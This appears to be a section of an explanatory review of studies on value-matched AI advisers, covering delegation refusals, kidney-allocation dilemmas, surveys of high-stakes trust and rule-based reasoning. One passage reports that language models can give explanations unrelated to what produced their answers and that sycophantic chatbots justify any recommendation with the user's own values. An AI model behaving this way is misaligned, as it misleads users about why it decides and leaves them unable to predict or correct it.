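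Participants refused every adviser more often as the AI's role grew, in 12 per cent of choices about consulting, 27 per cent about drafting and 38 per cent about acting. The comparison between consulting and acting is the most reliable because both used the same six tasks, while the drafting questions involved different situations. Whether the task affected other people made little difference. When the AI would act, participants refused every adviser in 40 per cent of choices about charities, job applicants and forum posts, and in 37 per cent of those about their own relationships and reputation.

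A related experiment, *Capable but Amoral?* (Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues, 2022), compared human and AI experts who either advised on ethical decisions or made them. Participants considered the AI more capable than the human but less morally trustworthy. Someone with that opinion could reasonably want an AI's advice but still want to make the decision herself.

Participants with the clearest priorities were more likely to refuse help. The researchers divided participants into three groups by the gap between their competing value scores. In the group with the widest gaps, 17 per cent of choices were refusals to consult the AI and 41 per cent were refusals of a draft, compared with 5 and 16 per cent in the group with the narrowest gaps. There was no reliable difference in refusals to let the AI act. Clear priorities are the easiest for an AI to match, but people who have them may also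 need less help deciding.

All three advisers matched the participant in some way, so the refusals don't show whether matching makes people more willing to delegate. An adviser built from a stranger's questionnaire would have provided the comparison. Participants also knew the tasks were imaginary and that no adviser would actually send an apology or give money away.

### Similar values and decisions about kidneys

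In *How does Value Similarity affect Human Reliance in AI-Assisted Ethical Decision Making?*, Narayanan, Yu and colleagues (2023) gave people high-stakes dilemmas about kidney allocation. Some participants had no AI, some received recommendations from an AI with values similar to their own, and others from an AI with dissimilar values.

The dissimilar AI had more effect on decisions overall. But when participants disagreed with an AI's recommendation, they were more likely to change their decision if the AI was similar to them. As with the human-like aids in the previous section, the similar AI's recommendations probably differed from people's decisions too rarely to change many of them. If one AI advised a whole hospital, it might therefore most influence the staff whose priorities were least like its own.

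People may have deferred to the similar AI because their disagreements with it were over close decisions. Suppose a participant and an AI both give life expectancy about twice the weight of waiting time. They will agree about most patients and disagree mainly when two patients have nearly equal claims, so she loses little by changing her mind. When an AI with very different priorities disagrees with her, she may strongly prefer the patient it didn't choose.

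Narayanan and colleagues attribute the effect to the values the similar AI displayed in its recommendations, not to whether participants saw it as similar to them. But Mehrotra and colleagues found that participants trusted an AI more when they saw it as similar to themselves. Both could be right, because Narayanan's experiment measured changes in decisions and Mehrotra's measured ratings of trust. A participant could change her mind about a close decision without thinking about whether the AI resembled her.

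### What people say they want when lives are at stake

Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should learn to build AI that reasons as its user would with enough time and information and reports this reasoning truthfully. They claim that some people and organisations may not trust any other kind of AI to make high-stakes decisions for them, not that such an AI is always best.

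To find out whether people want such an AI, the researchers surveyed 150 Americans, then excluded eight who had finished unusually quickly or slowly. Respondents read about three kinds of AI. The first reasoned as "a thoughtful, informed person" would and explained itself accurately. The second also explained itself accurately, but its reasoning could feel foreign. The third could not explain itself accurately. The researchers told respondents to assume that all three were equally accurate.

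Clear majorities preferred the human-like AI in 5 of 16 uses, including medical allocation, bail, military targeting and advice on moral dilemmas. Respondents leaned towards the foreign-reasoning AI for fixing software, assessing investment risk and spotting credit card fraud. These answers concern human reasoning in general, so they don't show that respondents prefer an AI with their own values. A thoughtful, informed person might still rank patients very differently from the respondent.

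In later questions, respondents imagined running a short-staffed hospital that used AI to allocate kidneys, and rated how desirable six qualities of the AI would be. They did the same for a self-driving car that had to choose whom to hit. Most considered accuracy essential. Just over a quarter considered it essential that the AI make decisions "similarly to how you would with sufficient time and information", and about another quarter considered this very desirable. More than half wanted truthful explanations, easily understood explanations, a way to adjust the AI's reasoning, and correction of errors or biases that they would be prone to themselves.

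Deciding "similarly" could mean making the same decisions or making them in the same way. To separate the two, respondents to a ranking question had to assume that every AI would match their decisions equally well. Their top choice was an AI that reasoned as they would want to, was easy to understand and let them modify its reasoning. Their second choice was the same AI without the option to modify its reasoning, ahead of an equally understandable AI that they could modify but that reasoned differently.

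This seems to conflict with the study of everyday dilemmas, where people did not choose the full match significantly more often than the decision match. The difference may be due to the stakes or to the method. The survey told respondents which AI shared their reasoning, whereas people reading about Maya had to notice it themselves, and someone who wants shared reasons may not recognise them.

The survey also compared high-stakes and low-stakes decisions, this time without mentioning kidneys. Respondents thought of their own examples, often medical treatment for high stakes and films or restaurants for low stakes. They then rated, on a scale from 0 to 5, how much each of five qualities would increase their trust in an AI. The table shows how much higher the ratings were for high stakes.

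| Quality | Increase when stakes are high |
|---|---|
| Clear explanation in advance | 0.80 |
| Corrects the user's errors and biases | 0.76 |
| Accuracy and reliability | 0.65 |
| The user can adjust how it decides | 0.55 |
| Decides as the user would | 0.37 |

When more was at stake, respondents gave more weight to an AI deciding as they would, but this was the smallest of the five increases. The increase for an AI correcting their mistakes was about twice as large. All five increases were statistically significant.

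### How shared reasons could predict new decisions

The main argument for matching reasons as well as decisions is that an AI can agree with its user for a long time and then disagree with her when a new kind of case arises. Suppose a hospital administrator gives each kidney to the patient who would gain more years of life from it, unless the difference is less than five years, in which case she chooses whoever has waited longer. An AI trained on her past choices adds the years each patient would gain to the years they have waited, and picks the patient with the higher total.

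| Patient A | Patient B | Her choice | AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains 15 years, waited 1 | Gains 8 years, waited 4 | A | A |
| Gains 9 years, waited 1 | Gains 8 years, waited 4 | B | B |
| Gains 12 years, waited 1 | Gains 8 years, waited 4 | B | A |
| Gains 15 years, waited 1 | Gains 8 years, waited 12 | A | B |

If most pairs of patients resemble those in the first two rows, the AI will have an excellent record of agreeing with her. She won't learn of the problem in the last two rows from that record, but she would from a truthful account of how the AI decides.

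People seem to use rules like hers. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people about who should receive a kidney. The participants gave different weights to patients' characteristics and simplified their decisions with rules of thumb. According to the 2026 paper by Keswani and colleagues, many used rules with thresholds, which AI models that only add up points can't reproduce.

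An AI may not need to share every detail of a person's reasoning. Keswani and colleagues cite research by Borders and colleagues (2025) in which medics said they would delegate triage to a colleague who accepted more or less personal risk than they did, within professional limits. But medics who ignored group membership often refused to delegate to a colleague who favoured patients from their own group. A single alignment score would miss this distinction, so an AI with several tolerable differences could score lower than one with a single unacceptable difference.

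### When stated reasons do not drive the choice

An AI's stated reasons help predict its decisions only if those reasons produce the decisions. The replies about Maya show how easily a language model can write a reason for either option. The researchers set the decision and the value in advance, and the model wrote an argument connecting them. In all eight dilemmas, the reason match cited participants' own values but recommended against them. If it did the same in the new tasks, anyone who chose it for its reasons would have got decisions that went against their own values.

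Even without instructions to do so, a deployed language model can give an explanation that differs from whatever led to its answer. Keswani and colleagues cite evidence that this happens often, even when a model writes out its reasoning step by step. A sycophantic chatbot can also justify any recommendation with values the user has just mentioned. So people may trust an AI for its reasons even when those reasons don't help them predict its next decision.

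One solution is to use simpler models whose rules an engineer can inspect. The engineer can then check whether an explanation is truthful, but the model may still not reason as the user does. The AI in the kidney example could truthfully report that it adds up years gained and years waited, and the administrator would then know that it does not reason as she does. Keswani and colleagues therefore want new methods that learn people's rules from their explanations as well as their choices. Critics reply that this would need too much information about each person, or produce less accurate AI. Keswani and colleagues propose starting with narrow tasks, where there is less to learn, and cite early work in which matching people's reasoning did not always reduce accuracy.

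Even truthful reasons may not affect trust if people pay little attention to them. In the triage pilot with civilians, for example, explanations made no reliable difference. To test whether shared reasons help people anticipate an AI's behaviour, researchers could show some participants only the AI's past decisions and others its reasons as well, then ask both groups to predict its decisions in new cases.

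### Copying or correcting the user's reasoning

People may not want an AI to copy how they actually decide. Keswani and colleagues describe a hiring manager who says she values educational diversity but whose choices strongly favour graduates of elite universities. An AI trained on her choices would copy a preference she may not endorse, while one trained on what she says would choose differently from how she has been choosing. Keswani and colleagues propose showing her the conflict and letting her decide whether the AI or her own choices should change.

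They would rather an AI match people as they are when "calm and rested" than as they are under stress, but this is harder to check. A researcher can compare an AI's decisions with those a doctor made at four in the morning, but there is no record of what she would have decided on the same cases after a night's sleep. The researcher would have to rely largely on whether the doctor approves of the AI's reasoning.

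A doctor's approval of an AI's summary of her values may depend on what the AI tells her. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Chan, Doyle and colleagues gave people random statements about their values, presented as an AI's assessment. They found some evidence that this false feedback affected people's judgements about who should receive a kidney. Asking the doctor to confirm the summary might therefore change the values the AI is supposed to copy. She could guard against this by writing down how she would rank the patients, and why, before she sees the summary.
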